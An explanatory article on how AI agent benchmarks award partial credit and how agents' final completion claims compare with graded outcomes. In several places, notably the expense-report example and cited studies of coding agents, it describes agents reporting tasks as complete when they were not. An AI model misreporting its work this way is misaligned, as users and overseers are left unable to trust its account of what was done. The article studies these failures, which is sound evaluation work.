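# Partial credit and completion claims on partly finished agent tasks

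## Checkpoints, final reports and the question they raise

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through tools such as a web browser, a command line or an e-mail account. It takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action, repeating this for dozens or hundreds of steps until it stops or runs out of time. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Many benchmarks give partial credit for partly finished work, so an attempt can score 40 or 80 per cent. The agent usually also writes a closing message, in which it may state that the task is done. The score comes from the benchmark's rule and the message from the agent, so the two can conflict.

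A run is one attempt at one task, together with the record of its commands, clicks and messages. A grader then scores the run. Many graders are programs that check the environment in which the agent worked by opening the file, querying the database or running the tests. When a program can't judge the result, such as whether a summary covers the main points, benchmark builders use a second language model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a flight-booking agent to illustrate the difference between what an agent says and what it achieves. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

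The verified outcome is what the grader finds there, independently of what the agent says. But graders can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, among other faults. After fixes, and with a less restrictive setup around the model, the score rose to 95 per cent. An agent that had claimed success on one of those tasks might have been right even though the grader marked it as failed. So when a verified outcome contradicts an agent's claim, that is strong evidence against the claim, but not proof.

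A checkpoint is a condition on the agent's work that the grader checks separately and awards points for, such as the file being in the right folder, the total on the sheet being correct, or the colleague having received a message. A run that meets every checkpoint reaches full completion, while one that meets only some earns partial credit, a score between 0 and 1.

The final report is the agent's account, at the end of its work, of what it did. It contains a completion claim if it states that the task is done, whether in a sentence or in a status field that other software reads. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that developers rarely follow each action of a coding agent, so its report often becomes the main account of what changed. Other agents also depend on such accounts when they resume the work in a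 new session with no memory of the old one. Yang and colleagues distinguish the quality of the work from the accuracy of the account, since an agent can report an unfinished task accurately or misdescribe a finished one.

### Why benchmarks give partial credit

The simplest score is pass or fail. It suits short tasks, which have few outcomes between success and failure, but on long tasks it leaves out most of what the agent did.

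The clearest numbers come from *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, including reproducing experiments, repairing data pipelines and playing text-based games. Runs averaged 239 rounds of action and almost 89 minutes. Each task had several separately scored parts. Of the 782 runs, 50 (6.4 per cent) earned at least 95 per cent of the points, the threshold for a pass, and 241 (30.8 per cent) earned less than 5 per cent. The remaining 491 (62.8 per cent) fell in between, and a pass-or-fail score would have given them all zero, the same as runs that made almost no progress. Ninety of these earned at least three quarters of the points, so near-misses were almost twice as common as passes. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks, but its best run scored 0.94.

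Binary scores also make it hard to compare models. When Li and colleagues required every point for a pass, ten of the 17 models tied at zero tasks. Average partial scores break such ties, but small differences can mislead. The models with exactly one pass averaged between 0.27 and 0.32, and a gap that small may well be noise when each model ran each task only once.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) already objected in *AgentBoard* that success rates treat a nearly complete task and a barely started one as equal failures, and *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) makes the same objection for long desktop tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that gather and present knowledge, calls the success rate alone "too coarse" for tasks this hard and adds three looser measures.

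Partial scores also help with diagnosis and training. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) describes how repeated checkpoints show whether progress continues, stalls or is lost during a run. It also describes a use in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its attempts. If the only reward comes at the end of a long attempt and is almost always zero, the model has very little to learn from. Rewards for intermediate achievements give it feedback earlier.

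On some benchmarks, it is no longer true that nearly all runs fail. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7) on 50 simulated banking tasks, half of them single assignments and half conversations with a simulated employee. The models met every requirement in 34 to 55 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and the kind of task. Of all 1,600 attempts, the paper's counts add up to 658 with full marks, 812 with zero and 130 in between. So few attempts earned partial credit partly because the benchmark has gates, which are checks that set the whole task score to zero if the agent fails them, whatever else it achieved. The number of runs with partial credit therefore depends on the grader's rules as well as on the agents.

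Some of the failed attempts were partly finished. In 574 of the 800 single-assignment attempts, the agent reached the right main decision, but in 173 of those it then failed to complete the required actions. The individual checks also let Rupawalla see where attempts broke down, which he could not have seen from the overall scores alone. On one task, all 32 attempts scored zero, and all 32 had failed the same check, on how much money was available to pay suppliers. In an attempt he traced, the agent had read the amount already drawn on the loan and then left it out of the calculation.

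The case for partial credit is good, but it is about measuring progress. Anthropic recommends it with the example of a support agent that identifies a customer's problem and checks her identity, then fails to process the refund. Anthropic argues that this agent is meaningfully better than one that fails at once, which is surely right for a developer deciding what to fix. The customer has no refund in either case. If the agent tells her that the refund is on its way, the two steps it completed don't help her, and the partial score alone doesn't show that she was told this.

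### An expense report worth 8 of 10 points

In a hypothetical task, an agent must prepare an expense report for a manager. The task has five checkpoints, worth 10 points in total, and the agent meets four of them.

| Checkpoint | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Find the three source files | 2 | 2 |
| Compute the totals | 3 | 3 |
| Save the sheet in a shared folder | 1 | 1 |
| Ask the finance director about one unclear expense | 2 | 0 |
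| Send the manager the link | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** |

The missing step is plausible. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes a tax-form task in which contacting the finance director about ambiguous questions earns 3 of the 8 points.

Suppose two runs consist of exactly these actions and differ only in the closing message. In one, the agent writes, "The report is complete and sent" (the unqualified message). In the other, it writes, "The report is saved and the manager has the link, but I did not resolve one unclear expense with the finance director" (the qualified message).

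Both runs score 8 out of 10. The grader looks for the source files and the sheet, compares the totals with the correct ones, and searches the message log for a question to the finance director and a link to the manager. None of these five checks covers the closing message, so a candid agent and an overconfident one get the same score if the rest of their work is the same. A benchmark builder could add a check on that message. Rupawalla, for instance, requires agents to keep their status reports consistent as circumstances change.

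The agent loses the same two points in both cases, but the difference matters to the manager. With the qualified message, she knows which expense to ask about, and one short conversation may settle it. If she receives the unqualified message instead, she has no reason to look and may well approve a sheet with an open question in it.

Real agents do send unqualified completion messages. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 working sessions between developers and coding agents, includes a case in which a developer asked for an item-by-item check that a task was finished and that the feature worked. The agent answered that 10 out of 10 items were in place and that the functional chain was complete. In the next message, the developer reported an error showing that the database lacked a column the feature needed. The agent had produced the "10 out of 10" count itself,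 and nobody checked it independently until the developer tried to use the feature.

Some evidence also suggests that the two kinds of message deserve different amounts of trust. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of their work and found nine unsupported reports, all of which claimed completion. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them. These are small numbers from a single benchmark, and part of the difference probably arises because a report that admits a gap leaves less for the record to contradict. Still, the pattern is consistent with the risk being mainly in claims of completion. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which tested whether agents read all the files they had to review, likewise concludes that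 a final report is not a reliable proxy for what the agent did.

The expense report raises three questions, and the answer to one does not fix the answers to the others.

The score of 8 out of 10 depends on the designer's decision to make correct totals worth three times as much as saving the sheet. With equal weights, the run would also have scored 80 per cent, for meeting four checkpoints out of five, but only by coincidence. If the agent had skipped the totals instead of the question to the finance director, it would have scored 70 per cent under the points in the table and 80 per cent under equal weights. If the designer had made the question a gate, on the ground that nobody should submit an expense they do not understand, the same run would have scored zero.

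Whether a score of 8 out of 10 passes depends on the pass threshold, the score at or above which a run counts as a success. The run passes if the threshold is 75 per cent, but fails if it is 95 per cent or if the benchmark requires full completion. Whichever threshold the designer picks, the run with the qualified message and the run with the unqualified one get the same result.

Whether the unqualified message is false depends on what "complete" means, since "sent" is true: the manager has the link. If "complete" means that the agent met every requirement of the task, the verified outcome contradicts it, because the finance director never got a question. If it describes only the sheet, which exists and has the right totals, the agent has a partial defence, although the manager will still draw the wrong conclusion. It may also matter whether the agent noticed the unclear expense. An agent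 that overlooked it made a mistake and reported accordingly, whereas an agent whose record shows that it noted the expense and moved on had evidence that the task was unfinished when it wrote "complete".

The score is 8 out of 10 in all of these cases, so it does not distinguish them. The pass threshold cannot replace a judgement about the message either. Suppose a researcher counts a completion claim as false whenever the run fails. "The report is complete and sent" would then count as false with a threshold of 95 per cent but not with one of 75 per cent, although the agent did the same work and wrote the same sentence.

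## How checkpoint scores are computed

The same run can get very different scores on two benchmarks, because each has its own rule for turning checkpoints into a number. TheAgentCompany, the source of the tax-form task mentioned above, has a short rule, and later benchmarks mostly change one part of it or another. Xu and colleagues built a simulated software company with internal websites for code, documents, project tracking and chat, and wrote 175 tasks for an agent to do there. Language models play the agent's coworkers and answer its messages.

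### From a task description to a score

Each task begins with the task intent, an English description like one a manager might write. A human worker should be able to do the job from it without going back to the manager, although they may have to ask colleagues. The agent sees this description. The task also has a list of checkpoints with point values, a program that checks them (the evaluator), and code that sets up the files and websites before the run.

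The checkpoints test whether the agent took a required action, whether its data are correct, and whether it worked with colleagues as the task required. One project-management task has a checkpoint of each kind. The agent gets 1 point for opening the analytics page of the project-tracking site, 3 points for collecting all the required figures, and 1 point for posting a summary in the right chat channel.

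Most evaluators are short Python functions that check the environment, and some also read the record of the agent's actions, such as its browsing history. In 51 tasks (29 per cent), a language model does part of the judging, but the evaluator runs a keyword match first and uses the model only as a fallback. Xu and colleagues also include an override that grants full credit when the final deliverable is correct but the evaluator scored an intermediate step incorrectly.

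The paper's worked example is a task about managing a sprint, a short planning period in software development. The agent moves the unfinished issues to the next sprint (2 of 2 points) and notifies the people responsible (1 of 1). It then downloads the code but fails to run the script that measures test coverage, so it gets partial credit for that checkpoint (1 of 2). It does not share the summary report (0 of 2) or incorporate the manager's feedback (0 of 1). It scores 4 of 8 points in total.

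The score of this run is 0.25, though, because Xu and colleagues use the following formula:

S_partial = 0.5 × (Result / Total) + 0.5 × S_full

Result is the number of points earned, Total is the number available, and S_full is 1 if the agent met every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Half of the score depends on the share of points earned, and the other half is a bonus for full completion. The sprint run earned 4 of 8 points, so it gets no bonus and scores 0.5 × 4/8 = 0.25.

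The expense report from the previous section, with 8 of 10 points, would score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the agent had also asked the finance director about the unclear expense, it would have earned the last 2 points and scored 1.0. Those 2 points together add 0.60, while the first 8 add 0.05 each. The difference arises because an agent that misses any checkpoint loses the bonus as well as that checkpoint's points.

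Xu and colleagues chose the bonus to reward full completion strongly, but it also makes the scores easy to misread. An unfinished run always scores below 0.5, so no single run can score between 0.5 and 1. Someone who sees 0.40 may think the agent did less than half the work, when it earned four fifths of the points.

### What the published averages imply

When Xu and colleagues published these results, the best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fully completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3 per cent. Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, summarises an earlier round in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 24 per cent of tasks fully completed and an average partial score of about 34 per cent. These figures are out of date (the Gemini model that Rupawalla tested on banking tasks is Gemini 4 Argon), but they illustrate how to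 read a completion rate alongside a partial score.

The average partial score is half the average share of points plus half the completion rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gives

39.3 = 0.5 × (average share of points) + 0.5 × 30.3

and so an average share of points of 78.6 − 30.3 = 48.3 per cent. The model earned almost half of the available points, which neither published number shows directly.

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks, which account for 30.3 of those 48.3 percentage points because each completed task scores 100 per cent. The other 18.0 percentage points come from the 69.7 per cent of tasks it left unfinished. Dividing 18.0 by 69.7 gives about 26 per cent, so the model earned on average about a quarter of the points on tasks it did not finish.

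The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 24.0 and 34.4 per cent, gives an average share of 44.8 per cent overall and about 27 per cent on unfinished tasks. Gemini therefore led by finishing more tasks. It got no further than Claude on the tasks it left unfinished, but those may well have been harder, since it had completed some that Claude could not.

Milsom extended TheAgentCompany with 12 wealth-management tasks, such as computing a client's net worth from several files. He wrote two versions of each task, one of which gave more detail, such as the file path and the layout of the output. Agents generally met more checkpoints and completed more tasks with the more detailed version. He also found that agents lost more by failing to find files, save to the right path or deliver the result than by making arithmetic errors. A checkpoint score therefore depends partly on how clearly the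 task description states what the evaluator checks. An agent that computes the right net worth but saves it in the wrong folder fails that checkpoint, and how serious this failure is depends on whether the agent was told which folder to use.

### Scoring the result or the steps towards it

The point for opening the analytics page rewards a step, and the agent keeps it even if it then closes the page and collects nothing. *OSWORLD 2.0* avoids giving credit for such steps by scoring only the final state of the computer. Its evaluator compares that state with all the task's checkpoints and ignores the order in which the agent met them, so different routes to a correct result earn the same credit.

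The 108 tasks average 27.25 checkpoints each. With equal weights, one checkpoint would be worth a little under 4 per cent of a task, compared with 20 to 60 per cent in the project-management task above. Having so many checkpoints makes the score less sensitive to any single check, but it also lets an agent miss an essential checkpoint and lose very little, unless the builder gives that checkpoint more weight.

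Language-model judges determine 11.53 per cent of the total score on OSWorld 2.0 and no more than half of the score on any task. They assess, for example, whether an edited picture meets the visual requirements. Before using a judge, the benchmark's builders test it on examples they have labelled themselves, including wrong results that look nearly right.

They also search for two opposite errors that matter when comparing a score with an agent's claim. An agent may earn credit without doing what the user asked, which makes a false claim look true. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route and the evaluator checks only the waypoints, a driving route passes too. A correct solution may also lose points because a check is too rigid, say about formatting, which makes a true claim look false.

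Checking only the final state can miss whether the agent acted in time. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark from Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, simulates everyday tasks such as planning a family trip or following a rental dispute. A typical task covers 29 simulated days in 24 stages, and the evaluator runs after each stage. A warning about a deadline is of little use once the deadline has passed, but the final state might look the same whether the warning came early or late. Most of the checks therefore test what the agent had done by a particular stage.

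### Gates and degrees of quality

The rules so far all add up points. Agents' Last Exam, which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) developed with more than 250 industry experts, mostly uses a different pattern, called gate-and-score. The evaluator first checks a basic condition, the gate, such as whether the file opens or whether a cutting tool's path avoids collisions. It measures the quality of the result only if the result passes.

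The evaluator in effect multiplies the quality score by 1 if the work passes a required check and by 0 if it fails. This suits tasks where one defect makes the rest worthless. A machining program that will crash the tool, for example, is useless however accurate the shape would have been. But a zero is harder to interpret, because the agent may have done nothing or may have done nearly everything and failed the check.

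The second half of the pattern changes what partial credit means. On TheAgentCompany, 8 of 10 points usually means that something is missing. On Agents' Last Exam, a score of 0.8 may mean that the whole part exists but its surface deviates somewhat from the reference. Expert reviewers judge how much deviation to tolerate, and Sun and colleagues ask them to set limits that are neither impossibly narrow nor too permissive. Because the same fraction can reflect either a missing step or a complete part that deviates from the reference, "the part is finished" is a different sort of statement in each case.

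For some tasks without a gate, the evaluator averages a checklist of yes-or-no conditions or the scores of several files. Sun and colleagues reject tasks whose only proposed check is asking a language model whether the result looks right. When a check requires a model, for instance to judge a video clip, the model answers narrow yes-or-no questions, and code combines the answers into a score.

### One run, several averages

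KNOWS, the benchmark in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, has two levels of checks. Each of its 110 tasks has about six checkpoints, and each checkpoint consists of several evaluation steps, for a total of about 25 steps per task. A full success requires every step to be correct. The three looser measures combine the steps differently:

- Average Successful Checkpoints (ASC) is the share of checkpoints in which every step is correct.
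- Average Checkpoint Fraction (ACF) takes the share of correct steps in each checkpoint and averages these shares.
- Step Fraction (SF) is the number of correct steps divided by the number of all steps, regardless of checkpoint.

One KNOWS task asks for a teaching presentation on the history of video games and has four checkpoints with 22 steps. Suppose an agent makes a good title slide and a good summary but gets most of the content slides wrong (the results here are invented):

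| Checkpoint | Steps | Correct steps | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title slide | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Content slides | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Summary slide | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Pictures on the content slides | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| **Total** | **22** | **15** | |

The agent got two of four checkpoints fully correct, so ASC is 0.50. ACF is the average of the last column, 0.75. SF is 15/22, or 0.68, which is lower than ACF because the content slides have the most steps and so count for more. TheAgentCompany's formula, with one point per step, would give 0.34. The full-success score is zero because two checkpoints are not fully correct.

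The measures also diverge in the published results. The best agent, Perplexity's AI browser Comet running on Claude Opus 4.7, fully succeeded on 2.7 per cent of tasks and averaged 35.4 per cent on ASC, 70.0 on ACF and 64.7 on SF. Rankings can also change with the measure. GPT-5.5, working from a text description of each web page, beat Claude Opus 4.7, which was also given screenshots, by 20.6 to 16.7 per cent on ASC, but Claude was slightly ahead on ACF (42.5 to 41.9) and SF (39.1 to 38.0). The ACF and SF gaps are too small to mean much, but the larger ASC gap suggests that GPT-5.5 completed more whole checkpoints while Claude spread its correct steps over more unfinished ones.

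For one of Comet's slide decks, ASC came closest to what a user would say. The layout was so messy that nobody could have used the deck, yet it scored 0.54 on ACF and 0.59 on SF, compared with 0.14 on ASC. Strict measures seem to do better here because a slide with the right text in the wrong place passes several steps but is still a bad slide. However, this is one example, and ASC has its own weakness, since it gives a checkpoint with one trivial error the same zero as an empty one.

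Steps also depend on each other. If a picture is missing, the evaluator can't check its position or its credit line, so one omission can cause several steps to fail. Of Comet's 124 failures on one group of structural checks, 84 came from variants of a single task in which it produced a deck without the requested slide structure. A low SF can therefore come from one large mistake or many small ones.

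The evaluators are imperfect. An expert who had not written the evaluators independently judged 100 of their decisions and agreed with 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for open-ended work, but the expert still disagreed with nearly one decision in five, so a difference of one or two steps between runs is weak evidence that one run is better.

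### Giving more weight to what matters most

A builder can use criticality weights to make some failures lower the score more than others without reducing it to zero. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) split each of their 396 tasks into three to six parts and assign each part a weight, so that the weights for each task add up to 1. Their Graceful Degradation Score is the sum of the weights of the parts the agent completed correctly.

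In one of their tasks, the agent has to repair a program that sends a separate database query for every record when one query would do. Identifying the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the test suite 0.20. An agent that only finds the cause gets a quarter of the credit without repairing anything. One that does everything except pass the tests gets 0.80. A developer who can't merge code with failing tests might well order the weights differently.

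VibeLifeBench applies the same idea on a larger scale. It has 12,261 weighted checks, with a median of 58 per task, and the score is the share of the total weight that the agent earns. Safety checks carry the largest weights, so leaking personal information or breaking a fixed budget lowers the score much more than a cosmetic slip does. The stated aim is to prevent an agent from hiding an unsafe action behind many routine successes.

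It is less clear how far the weights achieve this. The checks that span several stages or examine the final result make up 19.1 per cent of all checks and 26.8 per cent of the weight. A task with 58 checks and these proportions would have about 11 of them, worth on average 2.4 points out of 100 each, compared with about 1.6 for an ordinary check. Safety checks weigh more than this average, and one unsafe action may fail several of them. But the agent keeps the rest of its score, which it would lose with a gate. If an action is unacceptable, a gate makes more sense than subtracting a few points.

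The weights pull scores down. Claude Opus 5, the best model on VibeLifeBench, passed 44.9 per cent of the single-stage checks and about 31 per cent of the cross-stage and final checks, or about 42 per cent of all checks, but its score was 32.5. The extra weight of the cross-stage and final checks explains only about one point of that gap. Averaging over tasks instead of checks may explain some of the rest, but the most likely explanation is that the model also failed the heavier checks more often within each group.

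*VibeLifeBench* also differs from the expense report by checking what the agent tells the user. Some checks test whether the agent's reply is consistent with the results of its actions. An agent that writes "I have booked the hotel" when no booking exists could fail such a check. This failure lowers the same total as any other failed check, so a user who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the agent lost points for a false statement or a missed calendar entry.

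### Credit for doing nothing

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest rule, scoring the share of checkpoints the agent met, with each counting the same. The benchmark tests agents on macOS, and 140 of its 676 tasks involve several applications and have checkpoints, 4.1 per task on average. If the task is to create a calendar and add three events, the calendar and each event are separate checkpoints, so an agent that misses one event scores 0.75.

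Working only from screenshots with mouse and keyboard, GPT-5.4 fully completed 48.6 per cent of these 140 tasks and scored 64.1. The score includes no completion bonus, so the 15.5 points above the completion rate all come from the 51.4 per cent of tasks it left unfinished, which earned about 30 per cent credit on average. Some of that credit may not reflect any work by the agent.

Some checkpoints test whether the agent left existing files alone or avoided attaching a wrong label. They catch harmful mistakes, such as deleting a folder while adding events, but an agent can also pass them by doing nothing. Two small models, both versions of InternVL3.5, could not produce commands in the format that the OpenClaw framework needs. They stopped after one step and completed no tasks, but still scored 4.9.

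An agent that disturbs something and leaves the task unfinished can score lower than one that never started. On the checkpoints about the state of applications, the two idle models scored 8.7 per cent, while the smaller one scored 8.2 per cent when it operated the desktop in the screenshot setup. This difference is tiny and could be chance.

Correcting for the points an agent gets for doing nothing makes little difference for strong agents. If doing nothing scores 4.9, GPT-5.4 gained 59.2 of the remaining 95.1 points, or 62 per cent, which is close to its reported 64.1. The correction matters more for weak agents. UI-TARS-72B-DPO and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, two models built for operating screens, both completed 1.4 per cent of the tasks and scored 12.9 and 8.9. Subtracting 4.9 leaves 8.0 and 4.0, so the first model achieved about twice as much as the second, and more than half of the second model's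 score came from the starting points. The correction is rough, because an active agent can also lose the credit that an idle one keeps.

Other benchmarks could have the same problem. In the database task from Khanal and colleagues, a check that the data are intact would presumably pass on an untouched program if the evaluator ran that check on its own. The evaluators for KNOWS also contain what its builders call "benefit-of-the-doubt branches", where a step passes without a real check. A benchmark builder can easily measure the effect by running an agent that stops immediately and publishing its score next to the others.

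A gate avoids this problem. If an agent must leave the files intact to get any credit but earns no points for doing so, an idle agent passes the gate and scores zero. In the expense report task, a sixth checkpoint worth 1 point for leaving the source files unchanged would give an idle agent 1 of 11 points, or 9 per cent. If the same requirement were a gate, the idle agent would get nothing, and the agent that prepared the report would keep its 8 of 10.

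### Who sets the weights

The people who write the tasks usually also set the checkpoint weights. For TheAgentCompany, they were 20 computer science students, software engineers and project managers, who all co-wrote the paper and spent about 3,000 hours on the benchmark. Someone who had not helped create the tasks then reviewed each task's points to make sure they were consistent across tasks and matched the importance of each checkpoint.

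The points don't always follow importance, however. In one task, the agent has to download a database program (1 point), build it (3 points) and start it as a server that answers requests (2 points). Xu and colleagues explain that building it earns more because the agent has to change a setting to get through, so those points reflect difficulty. But the user asked for a running server, and an agent that only gets as far as the build receives 4 of 6 points without providing one. Points for difficulty are useful for comparing models' abilities, while points for importance are better for judging what a user received, so a score that mixes them is hard to interpret for either purpose.

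The other benchmarks rely on similar judgements from different reviewers. For OSWorld 2.0, two annotators independently complete each task and check that the checkpoints cover the main work with balanced weights. This is better than only reading the list of checkpoints, because someone who has just spent an hour and a half on a task knows which parts matter most. Sun and colleagues come closest to real practice. Their experts submit projects they have already completed in their jobs, along with a proposed way to evaluate them, and a committee of experts reviews the submissions.

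Equal weights also involve a judgement, because the builder decides how to divide the task. In the calendar task from Fu and colleagues, creating the calendar is worth a quarter of the score because there are three events. With ten events it would be worth one eleventh, although the calendar would be just as necessary. On KNOWS, a checkpoint with eight steps counts twice as much towards SF as one with four, but the two count equally towards ACF.

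The weights rest on expert opinion with some review, which is a reasonable start. A stronger test would compare them with something outside the benchmark, such as the time a person needs to finish the job from where the agent stopped. By that test, the 2 points for the question to the finance director and the 3 points for the totals may be too close together, since redoing the totals could take the manager an afternoon.

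## Progress rate: credit for the furthest point reached

Most of the benchmarks described so far score the agent's work once, at the end. AgentBoard scores it after every action and keeps the highest score, even if the agent ends in a worse state. Ma and colleagues call this measure the progress rate. They use it on nine kinds of text-based task with 1,013 individual problems, which they call environments. The tasks include household chores and science experiments in simulated rooms, text adventures, planning puzzles, shopping and browsing on websites, and work with tools such as a spreadsheet.

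### Matching the goal or counting subgoals

The progress rate has two forms. For some tasks, a program can compare any state of the environment directly with the goal, and the progress rate after t actions is the best match so far:

r_t = the maximum of f(s_i, g) over all states from s_0 to s_t

Here s_i is the state after i actions, g is the goal, and f is a matching score between 0 and 1. On spreadsheet tasks, f is the share of cells whose values match the corresponding cells in a correct sheet. On planning puzzles, it is the share of the goal's conditions that are met. For example, a goal might require block A to be on block B and block B to be on the table. If both blocks are on the table, only the second condition is met, so f is 0.5. If both blocks started there, an agent that does nothing gets 0.5, although Ma and colleagues state that progress starts at zero.

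Other tasks have intermediate states that are hard to compare with the goal. For these, Ma and colleagues split the goal into subgoals, which play the part of checkpoints, and use the share of subgoals matched:

r_t = the maximum of (1/K) × [f(s_i, g_1) + … + f(s_i, g_K)] over all states from s_0 to s_t

K is the number of subgoals, and f is now 1 if the state matches a subgoal and 0 otherwise. The program checks for a match by searching for a text pattern in the message the environment returns after each action, such as "You pick up the pencil" followed by a number.

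One of the household tasks is to clean an egg and put it in the microwave. It has four subgoals, each worth 0.25:

| Subgoal | Progress rate once reached |
|---|---|
| Open the fridge | 0.25 |
| Take the egg from the fridge | 0.50 |
| Clean the egg in the sink | 0.75 |
| Put the egg in the microwave | 1.00 |

In a GPT-4 run on a task of this kind, the progress rate stayed at zero until the agent opened the fridge, then rose to 0.25. Opening the fridge earns as much as putting the egg in the microwave, because all subgoals have the same weight. The program detects the last subgoal from a signal the household simulator sends when the agent achieves the goal, and detects the earlier ones with text patterns that Ma and colleagues wrote.

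### Why each problem has one sequence of subgoals

Ma and colleagues labelled the subgoals by hand. For several tasks, a graduate student worked through the problems in a purpose-built interface and recorded the observations that mark each subgoal. The annotators then checked their own labels, and two people inspected a sample from each task. They found errors in 25 per cent of the sampled text adventures, 10 per cent of the household chores, and 5 per cent or less in each of the other seven tasks. The team corrected these problems and any others with similar errors. The samples were small, so these rates are rough, but they suggest that good subgoals are harder to write for an open-ended adventure than for a database query.

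A fixed list of subgoals can give an agent too little credit when there is more than one way to reach the goal. In the science tasks, for example, an agent could vaporise a liquid with a stove or a blast furnace. If the subgoals mention the stove, an agent that uses the furnace achieves the goal but misses some of the credit, and its true report of success would look false. Ma and colleagues therefore changed the instruction to "vaporize liquid with a stove". They edited only about 4 per cent of the problems in the benchmark, but these included 36 of the 90 science problems (40 per cent). The other four edits were among the 112 problems in a grid-world task.

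The agent can still take detours without losing credit. If it has to find a red ball and go to it, it may visit a grey box first, because the detour passes through the same subgoals as the direct route.

The database questions are stricter. Ma and colleagues accept an answer as correct only if the agent looked it up through the appropriate steps, so an agent that gave the right answer from memory would still fail. They chose questions that the leading models of the time could not answer from memory, which should make this rare.

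### How well the measure agrees with people

To test the progress rate, Ma and colleagues collected 60 runs by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-67b on each of eight tasks. Four of the researchers read each run and rated its progress as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, without seeing the automatic score. Their average rating had a Pearson correlation above 0.95 (1 is a perfect linear relationship) with the progress rate on every task.

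That is a strong result, but the raters had helped to design the benchmark and probably agreed with its definition of progress. A correlation also shows only that two scores rise and fall together, so it would still have been 1 if the raters had given every run half its automatic score. The test provides little evidence about the decision to keep the maximum unless the sample includes runs in which the agent undid some of its progress, because the highest and final scores are otherwise the same.

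The progress rate separates models with similar success rates. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, both now outdated, completed 2.1 and 3.9 per cent of the tasks, but their average progress rates were 18.9 and 24.6 per cent. In repeated runs the progress rates were closer, at 19.1 and 22.6 per cent, but the gap still exceeded the reported margins of 1.9 and 0.2 points.

The level of these averages is harder to interpret than the difference between them. On the shopping task, Llama2-13b bought the right product in only 10.8 per cent of cases but had a progress rate of 63.5 per cent. The score for this task averages three pages (search results, product description and order confirmation). The results page gets the score of the best product listed on it, so an agent gets credit for a sensible search before it has chosen anything. Progress was easiest to make on shopping, which is one of nine tasks and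 contributes 63.5/9, or 7.1 points, more than a third of the model's overall average of 18.9.

### When an agent undoes its work

Suppose the agent in the egg task opens the fridge, takes the egg, cleans it, puts it back in the fridge and reports that the task is done. The agent's progress rate depends on whether the first three subgoals still count after the egg is back.

The agent in the egg task almost certainly keeps its 0.75, even though the user finds an empty microwave. The formula takes the share of subgoals matched by a single state, which could mean that earlier subgoals lose their credit. But the patterns describe passing events. The message that the egg is clean does not mention that the agent opened the fridge earlier, so if earlier subgoals lost their credit, even a perfect run could not get far beyond 0.25. A published step from one of the text adventures also suggests that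 agents keep credit. When the agent takes a shower, its progress rate rises from 0.43 to 0.57, which fits a move from three to four subgoals out of seven, although the game's message describes only the shower.

The planning puzzles show the loss more clearly, because the program compares the whole state with the goal after every action. In the following invented run, five blocks lie on a table, and the agent has to build a tower with A on B, B on C, C on D and D on E. It can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The agent forgets to put D on E first, notices the mistake after stacking the other blocks, and takes the tower apart:

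| Latest move | Conditions that hold now | Match with the goal now | Progress rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C onto D | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B onto C | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A onto B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A back to the table | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B back to the table | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C back to the table | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.75 |

If the agent stops here and writes "The tower is built", the claim is false, because no block is on top of another. A grader that scores the final state, like OSWorld 2.0's, would give the run zero. But the progress rate is 0.75, the same as for an agent that left the three upper blocks stacked.

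The example also provides the best argument for keeping the maximum. The agent was right to take the tower apart, because it could not move D with other blocks on top. At the peak it needed seven more moves (three to clear D and four to build the tower properly), but at the end it needed four. A score that fell as the agent took the tower apart would penalise it for correcting its mistake. Neither score measures the remaining work well, but the maximum at least records that the agent could stack blocks.

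For a completion claim, though, only the final state matters. "Done" means that the tower is there now, and having built three quarters of it earlier does not make that any truer. On AgentBoard, a progress rate below 1 is usually enough to refute the claim, because it means that the agent never reached the goal. A progress rate of 1 supports the claim but does not prove it, because if the run continued after the agent reached the goal, the agent may have undone the result before it reported.

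A benchmark builder could publish the final match next to the maximum. For tasks with a direct comparison, this takes no extra work, since the program already computes the match after the last action. It is harder for tasks with subgoals like those for the egg. After a perfect run, the agent is no longer holding the egg, so checking at the end whether it has "taken" the egg would make no sense. The builder would need separate checks on the result, such as whether the egg is clean and whether it is in the microwave.

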